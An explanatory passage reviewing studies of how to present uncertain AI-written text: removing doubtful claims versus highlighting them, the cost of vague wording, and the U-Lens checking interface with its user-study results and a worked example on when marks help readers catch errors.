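The test may have favoured removal. Its statements came from the original biographies, and the shortened text kept only the true ones, so participants could do well by rejecting whatever they couldn't find. That strategy works only if the system removes all the false claims and nothing else.

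The edited biographies were more accurate, so readers were right to find them more believable. But the model that wrote them was as unreliable as before. Someone who formed a good opinion of it from the edited text would trust it too much if they later used it without the filter, or with a worse one.

A realistic filter would miss some false claims and remove some true ones. Suppose a biography has 34 claims, 15 of them false, and the filter removes 70% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones. The reader then sees about 20 claims, of which four or five are still false. That is a big improvement, but the remaining errors are in text that looks as if someone has cleaned it. Highlighting based on the same estimates would mark about 14 claims and remove none, so readers could still see the roughly four true claims that the filter would have removed.

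Hiding claims also makes it harder to learn how often the system is wrong. The dots show that something is missing, but a vague sentence does not. In the experiment, participants' sense that they understood when the AI might be wrong was strongest with orange highlighting and weakest with vague text. These differences were in the direction one would expect, but they were not statistically significant.

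Vagueness can also remove the part of an answer that the user needs. A chatbot unsure of the age limit for the BCG vaccine could truthfully write that children can have it "for some time after birth". That would not help a health worker with a two-year-old patient, whereas a visible gap or a highlighted number would show her what to look up. Do and Geyer exclude high-stakes decisions and flawed or biased systems from their conclusions. As a compromise, they suggest letting readers reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over the answer.

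### Choosing what to check

Marking doubtful content may be most useful for deciding which claims to check when there isn't time to check them all. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this purpose. It marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, and places where parts of an answer seem to conflict. A side panel ranks these by priority, and each has a card that explains the possible problem and suggests how to check it.

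For words, sentences and passages, the ranking uses a simple score:

Priority = 1 − estimated probability that the claim is supported

The researchers estimated that probability with a statistical model that uses signals such as token probabilities. They trained it on thousands of pieces of AI-written text that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches. The score can be used to rank claims for checking, but not to determine whether they are true.

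Eighteen people used U-Lens for one long answer and a simpler design for another. The simpler design used the same statistical model as U-Lens to label each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could make up to five checks on each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on text without an error (out of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 |
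| Checked text judged correctly | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Time for the whole task (minutes) | 22.3 | 28.8 |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

U-Lens helped people find errors and finish sooner, but the improvement in their judgements was not statistically significant. Nearly everything they checked with U-Lens contained an error, so someone who called every checked item wrong would have scored about 97%, compared with 65% using the sentence labels. Participants using U-Lens therefore still misjudged many of the errors it led them to. The researchers did not report judgements of accurate and inaccurate text separately, so discernment cannot be calculated.

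Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest of the answer. One said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Others spent extra effort looking for problems the system might have missed.

This creates a trade-off that depends on what share of errors the system marks. In an invented example, readers of an unmarked answer catch 40% of its errors. With marks, they catch 70% of the marked errors but only 10% of the unmarked ones. Marks help only if they cover more than half of the errors. Marking 80% of errors would raise the share readers catch to 58%, while marking 30% would lower it to 28%.

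Mei and colleagues suggest that the interface state clearly what the system has not checked and let users switch between checking the marked text and reviewing the whole answer. Both ideas could make users less likely to neglect unmarked text. But the experiment compared U-Lens only with another set of marks, so it can't show whether people would have caught more errors by reading the answer with no marks.
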